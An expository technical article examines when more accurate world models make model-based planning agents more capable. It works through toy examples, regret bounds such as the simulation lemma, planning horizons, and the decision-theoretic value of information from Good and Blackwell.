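# Why more accurate world models make planning agents more capable, and when they do not

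## What does it mean to say that better world models make better planning agents?

A world model predicts what happens next in an environment, usually given an action that an agent might take. Engineers write some world models by hand, as when they program the rules of chess, and train others on recorded experience. A planning agent uses a world model to predict the results of different courses of action, then takes the one whose predicted results score best by its objective. Control engineers have worked this way for decades, and in artificial intelligence the approach is mostly called model-based reinforcement learning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the term "world model" as surprisingly ambiguous, since people use it for predictors of physical dynamics, video generators and learned simulators.

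The assumption that better predictions yield better plans is partly right. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, point out that this assumption is why researchers train and compare world models by their prediction error. Explaining which part is right requires some vocabulary and a small example.

### A robot, a room and a wet floor

A robot stands four squares from its charger, with a patch of wet floor between them. The robot can drive straight across in four moves or go round the patch in eight. If it drives onto the patch, there is an even chance that its wheels spin and it stays there.

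The *state* is everything about the room that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's square and whether its wheels have grip. An *action* is something the robot can do at each step, such as moving to the next square. Often an agent receives only an *observation*, such as a camera image, that shows part of the state. Zhu therefore uses the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for such problems. In this framework, the next state depends, with some randomness, on the present state and action, and the agent has to infer what it cannot see from its past observations and actions.

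A *reward* is a number that scores each step for the task at hand. The robot gets 1 for the move that reaches the charger and 0 for every other move. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the sum runs, and 20 is enough for the robot. With γ = 0.9, the straight route yields 0.9³ = 0.729 if it succeeds, and the detour yields 0.9⁷ = 0.478. Agents with long tasks need a γ closer to 1. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses 0.997 for an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, so a reward a thousand steps away still counts for about 5 percent of its undiscounted value.

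A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has observed, together with its task, to an action or to probabilities over actions. "Always go round" is a policy. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the classical form of a world model, which has one part that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward.

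The robot's choice of route depends on p, the model's forecast of the chance of getting stuck. Under the model, the straight route is worth 0.729 × (1 − p) and the detour 0.478, so a planner drives straight whenever p is below about 0.34. The true chance is 0.5, which makes the straight route worth only 0.365 on average. A planner that takes it gets about 0.11 less return than the best plan, and this difference is its *planning regret*.

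### Searching when acting, training in imagination

Platt defines planning in *Planning and Learning* as "any computational process that uses a model to create or improve a policy". This definition covers two quite different procedures.

One way to plan with a model is to search at the moment of acting. The planner proposes many candidate sequences of actions, runs each through the model, and scores the predicted outcomes by reward or by distance from a goal. It executes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Control engineers call this loop model predictive control. The best-known agent that searches with a learned model is MuZero (Schrittwieser and colleagues), which explores a tree of hypothetical moves before each real one. Its model is unusual because it is trained to predict the reward, the value (the return to expect from a position) and the policy,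 but not the next image or board.

The other procedure, imagination training, uses the model to train a policy. The policy acts inside the model, receives predicted rewards, and improves by ordinary reinforcement learning. Once trained, it acts without search. Dreamer is the standard example. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* reports that the third version of Dreamer outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. The fourth version obtained diamonds in Minecraft, a task of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, after learning only from recorded play.

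Textbooks call searching when acting "decision-time planning" and training in imagination "background planning". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, says the main attraction of decision-time planning is that one can train the model on data without rewards and then use it to optimise any reward function. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that with an accurate model, such an agent can quickly adapt its behaviour toward the optimum. The drawback is that searching takes time. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, a single planning call took 24 seconds on one simulated task. Background planning does its computation in advance, but the resulting policy is only as good as the simulated experience it was trained on.

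In both procedures the planner chooses which states and actions to query the model about. The distribution of these queries, called the *query distribution*, need not resemble the data the model was trained on. Suppose the robot's engineers recorded a month of driving in which an operator always went round the wet patch. A model trained on that month could predict every recorded move perfectly, whatever its value of p.

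### Accuracy of what, and where

The claim that one world model is more accurate than another is therefore incomplete without a measure of accuracy and a set of situations to average it over.

One-step error compares the predicted next state or observation with the real one. For multi-step error, the model predicts several steps ahead from its own earlier predictions before the comparison, so early mistakes feed into later ones. A likelihood score measures how much probability the model gave to what then happened. Researchers often score video models on image quality, and models of text environments on whether they match the next message exactly. These measures can disagree about which of two models is better, and a model can do well on any of them by correctly predicting details that no plan depends on, such as the wallpaper in the robot's camera images.

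Reports usually give a model's *one-step error*, which can mislead about long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction study of a model called LeWorldModel, compared three checkpoints whose one-step error spanned a sevenfold range. Checkpoints with lower error planned better toward near goals, but for distant goals the two most accurate did worse than a control that took random actions. Because there were only three checkpoints, and they also differed in how much context the model received, the study cannot show that accuracy itself caused the reversal. It does show that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest one-step error would have been a mistake for distant goals.

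Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) ran a much more tightly controlled experiment in *Not All Errors Matter*. An agent in a small grid must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task (positions, whether the agent carries the key, whether the door is open) and six are irrelevant, such as a colour and the positions of some wandering distractor objects. Wang and colleagues added noise to one group or the other and gave every model the same planner. Two models whose total error differed by 1 percent reached the goal in 97 and 37 percent of episodes. When the task was changed so that the colour decided which goal the agent had to reach, the ranking of models reversed, although no model's total error had changed. The artificial set-up is useful here because in a natural environment nobody knows in advance which numbers matter.

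Capability means the return or success rate that an agent reaches in the real environment on a stated set of tasks. It is a property of the model, planner and task together. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), a study of language-model agents, measures model accuracy and agent capability separately. It scores the model by exact match between predicted and real observations, and the agent by whether it completes the task within a fixed number of interactions. Separate measures are useful because the two scores do not always rise together. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models advise an agent in a simulated world of competing parties, Opus and Sol brought larger estimated gains in decisions than Kimi despite lower forecasting scores. Opus and Sol were better at inferring what was hidden and at predicting the direction of an action's effect.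 This seems to show that the forecasting score measured the wrong kind of accuracy, rather than that accuracy fails to predict capability.

A capable agent can also make up for a model that ranks plans poorly. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested two planners by executing the action sequences they had considered. Often the search had already found a successful sequence, but the model scored another one higher. Planning still succeeded because the agent carried out only the first part of each plan before looking again.

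### The argument, premise by premise

With the terms in place, the case for expecting better agents from better models runs as follows.

1. A planner's choice depends on the consequences that its model predicts.
2. Smaller prediction errors mean that the planner ranks its candidate plans more correctly.
3. A planner can query the improved model.
4. Somebody will connect the two.

If all four hold, an improvement in the model reaches the world as an improvement in what some agent can do.

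Almost by definition, a planner's choice depends on the consequences it predicts. But this dependence can be weak in agents that mix planning with trained habit, and learning to predict can help an agent that doesn't plan. Zhu cites Fast-WAM, which learned to predict future video and choose actions together, but acts without predicting future frames. It does about as well as systems that predict them. In such cases, learning to predict has probably improved the agent's internal representations. Better prediction and better action then go together, but not for the reason given in this argument.

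The link from *smaller errors to better ranking* carries most of the weight. The robot shows how it can break. Here are five forecasts of the chance of getting stuck, when the true chance is 0.5:

| Forecast p | Error | Straight route's value in the model | Route chosen | Real expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.073 | round | 0.478 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.656 | straight | 0.365 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.510 | straight | 0.365 |
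| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.437 | round | 0.478 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.365 | round | 0.478 |

The forecasts 0.9 and 0.1 are equally wrong but lead to different routes. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 halves the error but leaves the route unchanged, while going from 0.3 to 0.4 switches the robot to the better route and produces the entire gain. Replacing 0.9 with 0.3 also halves the error, but it makes the robot perform worse. This happens because a planner only compares plans, and an inaccurate forecast can still rank the better plan first. The same problem would arise with a likelihood score, which would put the five forecasts in the same order.

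Lu and colleagues also found only a loose link between prediction accuracy and planning in trained models. They continued training released visual world models and had each version choose from the same fixed set of 128 candidate plans, all of which they also executed in a simulator. Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, but the choice of plan improved by a statistically significant margin in only 7.

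Whether a planner can *query* the model is a question of engineering. A planner needs predictions of what would follow from a particular action, but a model trained on ordinary video doesn't take actions as input. It averages over whatever the people or machines in the recordings did. Zhu describes a common fix, an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive moments and infers the action that led from one to the other. With it, an agent can try to act out a future that the passive model has predicted, though there are some predicted futures it could not bring about. Speed also matters. Hafner and colleagues complain that earlier video models often needed many processors to simulate one scene in real time, which made them impractical for imagination training. Their own model runs in real time on one processor. It learned mostly from unlabelled video and needed only a small amount of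 labelled play to learn to respond to actions. Turning a passive predictor into one that a planner can use therefore takes extra work, but possibly not much.

No theorem bears on the last premise, which concerns people and incentives, but the incentives are strong. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that agents have surpassed humans mainly where trial and error takes little time or money, and that delay and expense hold them back elsewhere: a robot must wait for its hardware, a single action in machine-learning engineering can take days, and a scientific result can take months to check. The paper proposes that agents learn mostly inside world models and occasionally act in the real world to improve both the model and the agent. Researchers with that aim will connect a good predictor to a planner as soon as they have one. Some safety proposals,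 however, rely on predictors that nobody turns into agents, so they need this premise to be false.

### Three claims that share one sentence

"Better world models make better planning agents" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. Let J(M, P, T) be the real return that planner P achieves on task T using model M, and let M′ be a model with lower error than M on some fixed measure.

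The *strong claim* is that J(M′, P, T) exceeds J(M, P, T) for every planner and every task. It covers only planners that already use the model, so it assumes the connection between them and requires the first two premises to hold without exception. The robot with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 is a counterexample, so the claim is false. Even the weaker form, that a more accurate model never lowers J, is false.

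The *average claim* is that the improvements researchers make in world models tend to raise the return of the agents people build. Smaller errors only have to improve ranking more often than not, but the two premises about connection must also hold in practice, since a model that nobody plans with raises no agent's return. No single case can settle the claim. Experiments by Lu and colleagues give it modest support. When they tested the 18 combinations on fresh states, the chosen plans had improved on average in 16, though most of the confidence intervals included no change. Combinations with larger falls in error also tended to show larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.61).

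The *existence claim* is much weaker. It holds if, for every such M and M′, there is some planner P and some task T for which J(M′, P, T) is higher than J(M, P, T). The new model must improve at least one choice in some task, and a planner must be able to query it in principle, though nobody needs to have built that planner. The forecasts that refuted the strong claim satisfy this one. In a room where the robot's detour takes twelve moves instead of eight, the detour is worth 0.9¹¹ = 0.314, so driving straight, at 0.365, is the better plan. With the forecast of 0.9 the robot still takes the detour, but with the forecast of 0.3 it drives straight. For a single yes-or-no event, one can always find such a task by adjusting the length of the detour until the worse forecast falls on the wrong side of the threshold and the better one on the right side.

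The existence claim alone does not imply that any actual agent will improve, because somebody still has to build the planner and care about the task that the claim refers to. People who worry about the release of a strong predictor usually rely on the existence claim and the premise that somebody will connect the predictor to such a planner, so refuting the strong claim does not address their worry.

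### The converse

A different thesis often travels under nearly the same words: that a capable general agent must already contain a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of it in *General agents contain world models*. They consider environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see and can reach from one another, and goals that consist of up to n sub-goals to achieve in order. An agent counts as competent if, on every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. From the behaviour of such an agent alone, their algorithm recovers the probability P of each transition in the environment with an error of at most

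√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition happens half the time and an agent reaches 90 percent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 sub-goals, the algorithm can estimate the transition's probability from the agent's choices to within about 0.11. With up to 501 sub-goals, the error bound falls to about 0.03. The algorithm offers the agent either-or goals. The branch the agent pursues shows which one was more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices narrow down the probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to the settings in its title, and to less general agents, whose goals combine only two different sub-goals.

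The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, since such an agent can be optimal while its behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues also note that they have shown only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

None of this shows that a better model makes an agent more capable. The theorem is consistent with there being excellent world models that no planner can use. Richens, Abel and colleagues' poster of the same work, *General agents need world models*, summarizes the result as an inequality in which capability is at most the ability to understand and simulate the world. This sets a ceiling on capability, but an agent with a weak planner can be far below the ceiling and stay there when it rises. In their discussion, Richens and colleagues also claim that one can use an accurate world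 model to find good policies for any well-defined objective without further contact with the environment, but their theorem does not prove this. Their definition of an accurate model is also demanding, since it bounds the error on every transition, whereas the scores that developers report are averages.

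## How far do error bounds carry a better model into a better plan?

An error bound for a world model is a theorem that uses a limit on the model's errors to limit how much reward an agent can lose because of them. The standard one is the *simulation lemma*. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version for an agent that explores an unknown environment and must decide when it has visited a state often enough to trust its model there. They showed that the number of visits needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the horizon. This growth can still be steep, since doubling the horizon in their formula can multiply the visits by 256.

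### The simulation lemma

Most researchers now use a simpler form of the lemma, which *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives for rewards of any size. It compares a real environment with a model of it. Both have the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and rewards between 0 and R. The reward error e_R is the largest difference between a predicted and a true reward, over all states and actions. The transition error e_P is the largest L1 distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, also over all states and actions. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. If e_P = 0.02, the model misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability at any step, because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where the model predicts too little and once where it predicts too much.

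Write V for the real value of a policy from some state, meaning the return to expect from following it, and V̂ for its value in the model. The lemma states that for every policy and every starting state

|V − V̂| ≤ e_R/(1 − γ) + γ e_P R / (2(1 − γ)²).

The proof looks one step ahead. Let D be the policy's largest value error over all states. At any given state, the predicted reward is wrong by at most e_R. The model also sends the agent to the wrong next state with probability at most e_P/2, and since all values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), this adds an error of at most γ(e_P/2) × R/(1 − γ). Even at the right next state, the model's value can be wrong by up to D, which discounting reduces to γD. Therefore

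D ≤ e_R + γ e_P R / (2(1 − γ)) + γD,

and solving for D gives the lemma.

The inequality leaves out some information. Jamieson's lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning give the lemma as an exact equation for known rewards, in which the transition error appears only in the product (P − P̂)V. This product weights the error in each next state's probability by that state's value. Confusing two next states that have the same value under a policy therefore causes no error in the model's estimate of that policy's value.

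### From value error to planning regret

The lemma compares one policy in two environments, whereas planning regret compares two policies in the real one. Let π* be the best policy in reality and π̂ the policy that looks best in the model. Then

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]
≤ D + 0 + D
= 2D,

where D is now the largest value error of any policy. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because the planner chose π̂ for having the highest value in the model. The factor of two is there because the model can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one at the same time. If the planner's search is imperfect and finds only a policy within η of the model's best, the limit becomes 2D + η.

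Suppose R = 1, the model predicts rewards perfectly, and e_P = 0.02. The table gives the resulting limits, along with those from a sharper formula in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible return | 10 | 100 |
| Value error, simulation lemma | 0.9 | 99 |
| Regret, simulation lemma | 1.8 | 198 |
| Value error, Lobel and Parr | 0.83 | 49.7 |
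| Regret, Lobel and Parr | 1.65 | 99.5 |

No agent can lose 198 out of 100, so at γ = 0.99 the simulation lemma rules nothing out. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to how the usual proof adds up errors. It counts another 1 percent of misplaced probability at every step, and after more than 100 steps the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead follow the overlap between the model's and the real distribution over states. At least 99 percent of the overlap survives each step, so at least 90 percent remains after 10 steps and 37 percent after 100. For R = 1 this gives

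|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R)/(1 − γ(1 − e_P/2)).

They also construct a case in which the value error is exactly this large, so nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions.

A regret limit of 99.5 out of 100 guarantees almost nothing, but a better proof could barely lower it, because a small model error can cause a loss nearly that large. Suppose an agent must choose one of two machines and keep it. Machine A gives a reward of 1 at every step and never breaks down, so at γ = 0.99 it is worth 100. Machine B gives a reward of 0.02 at every step and is worth 2. In the model, A has a 1 percent chance at each step of breaking down for good, which lowers its value to 50.3. B has a 1 percent chance at each step of turning into a machine that gives a reward of 1 forever, which raises its value to 50.8. The planner picks B and loses 98 of a possible 100, although none of the model's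 probabilities is off by more than one percentage point. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements must come from training models differently, since sharper analysis of the same errors can add little.

### Long horizons

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter much. It is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. In the simulation lemma, the transition error term grows with the square of the effective horizon, because one wrong transition can lose the agent a whole horizon of reward, and a wrong transition can occur at any step. The reward error term grows only linearly, because a reward error affects only the step at which it occurs. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) infers that reward errors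 are less serious than transition errors.

Reward errors and state errors are harder to separate in a model that predicts rewards from its own imagined states. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves that such a model's reward predictions can degrade over a long imagined trajectory even if the reward predictor is accurate at one step, because the imagined states it receives drift away from the real ones. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives a planning bound for models that predict a compressed representation of the next observation, and part of that bound grows in proportion to the number of steps planned.

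If errors cost so much more over long horizons, an agent with a poor model might do better to plan less far ahead than its task extends. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked out when this is so. They separate the task's discount factor, γ_eval, from the planner's, γ, which may be lower. Suppose the agent knows the rewards and estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is then at most

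(γ_eval − γ)R / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √( log(2SAΠ/δ) / (2n) ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at this γ under some set of transition probabilities. The left-hand term is the loss from short-sighted planning, and it vanishes when the planner looks as far ahead as the task requires. The right-hand term is the loss from an inaccurate model. It falls with more data but rises with γ, partly because Π rises. At γ = 0 the best policy is to take the largest immediate reward (if there are no ties), so Π is 1. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy could be optimal for some transition probabilities, so there are many more wrong policies that the planner could choose because of noise in the data. Jiang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, like fitting too flexible a curve to too few points.

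Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions each, all with γ_eval = 0.99. The planning discount with the lowest regret was on average far below 0.99, and it rose as the data grew from 5 recorded trajectories to 50. More data also generally lowered regret. This supports the average claim, but only for tiny environments and for models that improve with more data of the same kind. In a larger problem, they gave a tree-search planner an accurate model but limited the number of trajectories it could simulate. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories.

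An engineer who installs a better model should therefore also reconsider the planner's horizon, because keeping the short horizon that suited the old model may forfeit part of the gain. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) proposes adjusting the horizon within a single environment, so that the agent plans further ahead from states where the model's accumulated error is small.

### Errors where the policy goes

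The simulation lemma uses the largest error over all states and actions, which nobody can measure for a sizable model. Other versions use an average error instead, but it matters which states and actions the average covers. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages over those the policy would visit inside the model. A test on held-out recordings averages over those visited by the policy that collected the data. For this case, the model-based reinforcement learning survey gives a second lemma, which adds a term for how far the new policy departs from that policy.

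This extra term can be much larger than the rest of the bound. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) prove a bound of this kind in *When to Trust Your Model*. Consider a model with no error on its data, γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, and a new policy whose action probabilities differ from the old one's by only 1 percent. The bound allows a gap of 400 between predicted and real return, even though the return itself can be at most 100. The bound has to be loose here because a model can fit its data perfectly and still be wrong elsewhere, as the robot's model could be about the wet patch.

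Janner and colleagues then considered how many steps to run the model when training a policy in imagination. Their method, MBPO, starts each imagined trajectory from a state the agent has visited and continues it for k steps. A larger k relies less on the old policy's behaviour and more on the model. Let ε_π be the difference between the new and old policies, and ε_m the model's error on the old policy's data. Their analysis has no information about the model's error on the states the new policy will reach, so it assumes an error of ε_m + 2ε_π there. Under this assumption, each extra step adds more error from the model than it removes by relying less on the old policy, so the bound is best at k = 0, where the model isn't used at all.

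To get a more realistic figure, they measured how the error of trained models grew as the policy moved away from the data. The growth was slower for models with more training data. Putting an error ε′ measured under the new policy into the bound changes the result, and a little algebra shows how: step k + 1 improves the bound whenever

γᵏ ε_π > ε′.

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05, and halving the error doubles the length to 138. If the error exceeds 0.1, the best length is zero again. These lengths give the best guarantee on the agent's return, not necessarily the best return, and in Janner and colleagues' experiments most of the benefit came from short rollouts. Still, the rule describes one way a more accurate model helps, which is by letting a policy learn from longer imagined rollouts.

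### Why a tighter bound is not a better plan

All these results give upper bounds on regret. Tightening a bound need not reduce the regret, which may already have been well below it. For example, a planner might have three plans to choose from, with true values of 10, 9 and 0.

| | True value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 7 | 9.4 |
| Plan 2 | 9 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Plan 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
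| Largest value error | | 3 | 0.6 |
| Limit on regret (2D) | | 6 | 1.2 |
| Actual regret | | 0 | 1 |

Model B is more accurate than model A on every plan, and its upper bound on regret is one fifth of model A's. But a planner picks the best plan with model A and the second best with model B.

Model A does well because its errors are all alike and cancel when the planner compares plans. An ordinary fault could produce this pattern, such as a reward predictor that is 0.3 too low at every step. At γ = 0.9, this makes every plan look 3 worse and leaves their order unchanged. Model B's errors are small, but it undervalues plan 1 by 0.6 and overvalues plan 2 by 0.5, which together outweigh the true difference of 1. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) makes the general point that lowering the average prediction error on the data is neither necessary nor sufficient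 for reducing regret. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* found the same reversal in trained models for distant goals.

An engineer who knew only the size of the errors would still be right to choose model B. In some other task, errors of up to 3 could make the chosen plan as much as 6 worse than the best one, whereas errors of up to 0.6 can never make it more than 1.2 worse. The bound is a good reason to prefer the more accurate model before seeing the results, but it does not predict which model will do better on a particular task.

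If every value error is smaller than half the difference between the best plan and the next best (0.5 in this example), the planner is certain to choose the best plan. More accuracy beyond that doesn't help the agent on this task. Wang and colleagues similarly prove that when a planner rounds the predicted state to a grid, errors too small to move a prediction into another cell don't change the chosen action.

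### Training the model and the policy on one bound

There is one kind of guarantee under which every improvement to the model counts, but it requires a different idea of improvement. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, derive a training score for the model from the agent's return instead of from prediction error. For any policy and any model, they prove that

log(expected real return) ≥ L,

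where L is the discounted sum of a modified reward that the policy expects to collect inside the model:

(1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ).

Here r is the ordinary reward, and p and q are the probabilities of the model's latest transition under the real environment and under the model. If the model produces a transition that would be very unlikely in reality, log(p/q) is strongly negative, so the policy gains little by relying on it. The policy and the model are both trained to increase L, and an increase from either one raises the lower bound on the real return.

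The proof requires positive rewards, since it takes their logarithm. It also requires the ratio p/q, which is unknown in real applications, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate it with a classifier that learns to tell real transitions from the model's. L is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the return only if that classifier is optimal. Even then, raising the bound may not raise the return, because there may be a gap between them. A more complicated version of the bound closes this gap at convergence, under further assumptions.

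In an environment with any randomness, the model that maximises L is also optimistic rather than accurate. It multiplies the true probability of each trajectory by the trajectory's return, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a gamble pays 1 or 3 with equal probability, for an average of 2. With a model that has the correct odds, a one-step version of the bound guarantees an average of only √3, about 1.73. With a model that gives the higher payment a probability of 75 percent, it guarantees the full 2. The penalty term prevents this optimism from overstating the return.

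Eysenbach and colleagues observed the same effect in a small grid world where random noise pushes the agent around. In their learned model, the noise pushed the agent toward the goal, and their agent solved the task faster than one trained by a standard method on a perfect model. But on simulated robots, the penalty discouraged exploration and made performance worse, so they removed it from the policy's reward. The agent then roughly matched MBPO on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. These results are evidence for the new way of training models, but the theorem does not cover them.

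### Which versions of the claim the bounds support

If a model makes no errors, D is zero, and a planner that searches it fully has no regret. A model close enough to perfect also guarantees the best plan, provided that no other plan is nearly as good. Because 2D shrinks to zero with the worst-case error, a long enough series of improvements must end in good plans, even if some of them make the agent worse. But the bounds do not guarantee that a single improvement will lead to a better plan if it leaves the model short of that accuracy, so they cannot support the strong claim.

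Error bounds are consistent with the claim that more accurate models improve plans on average, but they do not establish it, because they concern only the worst case. They also leave open whether any planner gains from a more accurate model, since they only limit losses.

For long tasks, the guarantees also become useful only when the model is very accurate. At γ = 0.997, the value Hafner and colleagues used for Minecraft, e_P must be no more than about 0.0003 to guarantee that regret stays below a tenth of the highest possible return. This means the model can misplace at most about 0.015 percent of the probability at any step, in any state.

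## Does a better forecast help every decision maker?

For forecasts of a single yes-or-no event, decision theory can say exactly who gains from a more accurate model.

Suppose frost will destroy a fruit grower's whole crop unless the grower protects the orchard overnight, which costs a share c of the crop's value. Protection pays whenever the chance of frost is at least c, so c is the grower's *threshold*. Compared with someone who knew the weather in advance, a grower who protects the trees on a frost-free night loses c, and one who leaves them unprotected on a frosty night loses 1 − c. The robot beside the wet floor faced the same kind of choice, with the detour as its protection and a threshold of about 0.34.

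Nights come in three equally likely kinds, with a 0, 0.2 and 1 chance of frost. Forecaster A cannot tell the second kind from the third and forecasts 0, 0.6 and 0.6. Forecaster B cannot tell the first from the second and forecasts 0.1, 0.1 and 1. Both are *calibrated*, meaning that frost comes as often as they forecast. For example, frost comes on 60 percent of the nights when A forecasts 0.6. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for frost and 0 for no frost. A lower score is better. The table gives expected Brier scores and the expected losses per night for two growers.

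| Forecasts for the three kinds of night | Brier score | Loss at threshold 0.15 | Loss at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Forecaster A: 0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Forecaster B: 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 0.06 | 0.057 | 0.02 |
| True chances: 0, 0.2, 1 | 0.053 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

B scores far better than A, and almost as well as the true chances. The grower with a threshold of 0.7 does much better with B, but the grower with a threshold of 0.15 should stay with A. On nights when the true chance of frost is 0.2, protection at a cost of 0.15 is worth buying. This grower buys it with A's forecast of 0.6 but not with B's forecast of 0.1. A's forecast is much too high on those nights, but the error costs this grower nothing. The strong claim therefore fails even with calibrated forecasters and a standard score.

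### Free information

Neither grower does worse with A or B than with the base rate. The general reason is that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who uses it rationally, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability that rests on more evidence if each probability is correct relative to the evidence behind it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof and traces its forerunners, including *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note that Ramsey left unpublished at his death in 1930.

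An agent must choose an act j without knowing which hypothesis Hᵢ is true, and act j has utility uᵢⱼ if Hᵢ is true. Before choosing, the agent can make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ,

which is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases in which the result would be Eₖ. An agent who doesn't look has to take the same act in all these cases, and can expect the largest value of Σₖ f(j, k) over all acts j. An agent who looks can pick the best act for each result, and can expect the sum over k of the largest f(j, k). This sum cannot be smaller, because an agent who looks is always free to ignore the result. The two are equal only if some single act is best whatever the result. The grower with a threshold of 0.7 is in this position with forecaster A. Neither 0 nor 0.6 reaches the threshold, so A's forecasts never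 change the decision and the loss stays at 0.12.

Good assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and revises its probabilities by conditioning on what it observes. He also assumes that the observation is free and that making it does not change the state of the world or the value of the acts. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) relaxes the assumption about conditioning by extending the result to evidence that shifts the agent's probabilities without making anything certain. Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem is false as usually stated, and questions the presuppositions of the proof. A prize for deciding without looking, for example, would violate those presuppositions. Information can also hurt an agent if others know the agent has it.

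Good's theorem protects a planner with a learned model less than it might seem to. The expected gain is calculated from the agent's own probabilities, so the agent has to know how far to trust the evidence, but many planners take their model's forecasts at face value. The theorem is also about adding information, whereas an engineer who installs a new model usually removes the old one. The low-threshold grower loses by replacing A with B but would lose nothing by keeping both. If A forecasts 0.6 and B forecasts 0.1, it must be the second kind of night, so having both forecasts is as good as knowing the true chances.

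### When one source is better for everyone

The mathematician David Blackwell worked out when an agent can safely replace one source of information with another. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, describes a source by the probability of each signal in each state of the world. One source is more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, an agent using the first can achieve any expected losses that the second allows. He proved that this holds whenever the second source is a *garbling* of the first, meaning that someone could produce its signals by adding noise to the first source's signals, without looking at the world again. For problems with two states, he also proved the converse, that the first source is more informative only if the second is a garbling of it. Sherman and Stein proved the general equivalence for sources with finitely many signals, and Blackwell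 (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed that restriction.

*Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) represents sources as matrices. A source E′ is a garbling of E if E′ = GE for some matrix G with no negative entries and columns that each sum to 1. Each column of G gives the probabilities of relabeling one of E's signals as each signal of E′.

Both A and B are garblings of the true chances, since each merges two kinds of night, so anyone who trusts the true chances does at least as well as they would with A or B. But neither forecaster is a garbling of the other. Relabelling A's forecasts can't reproduce B's, because B forecasts 1 only on nights when frost comes, and each of A's two forecasts is sometimes followed by a frost-free night. Relabelling B's forecasts can't reproduce A's either, because A forecasts 0 only on frost-free nights, and frost sometimes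 follows each of B's forecasts.

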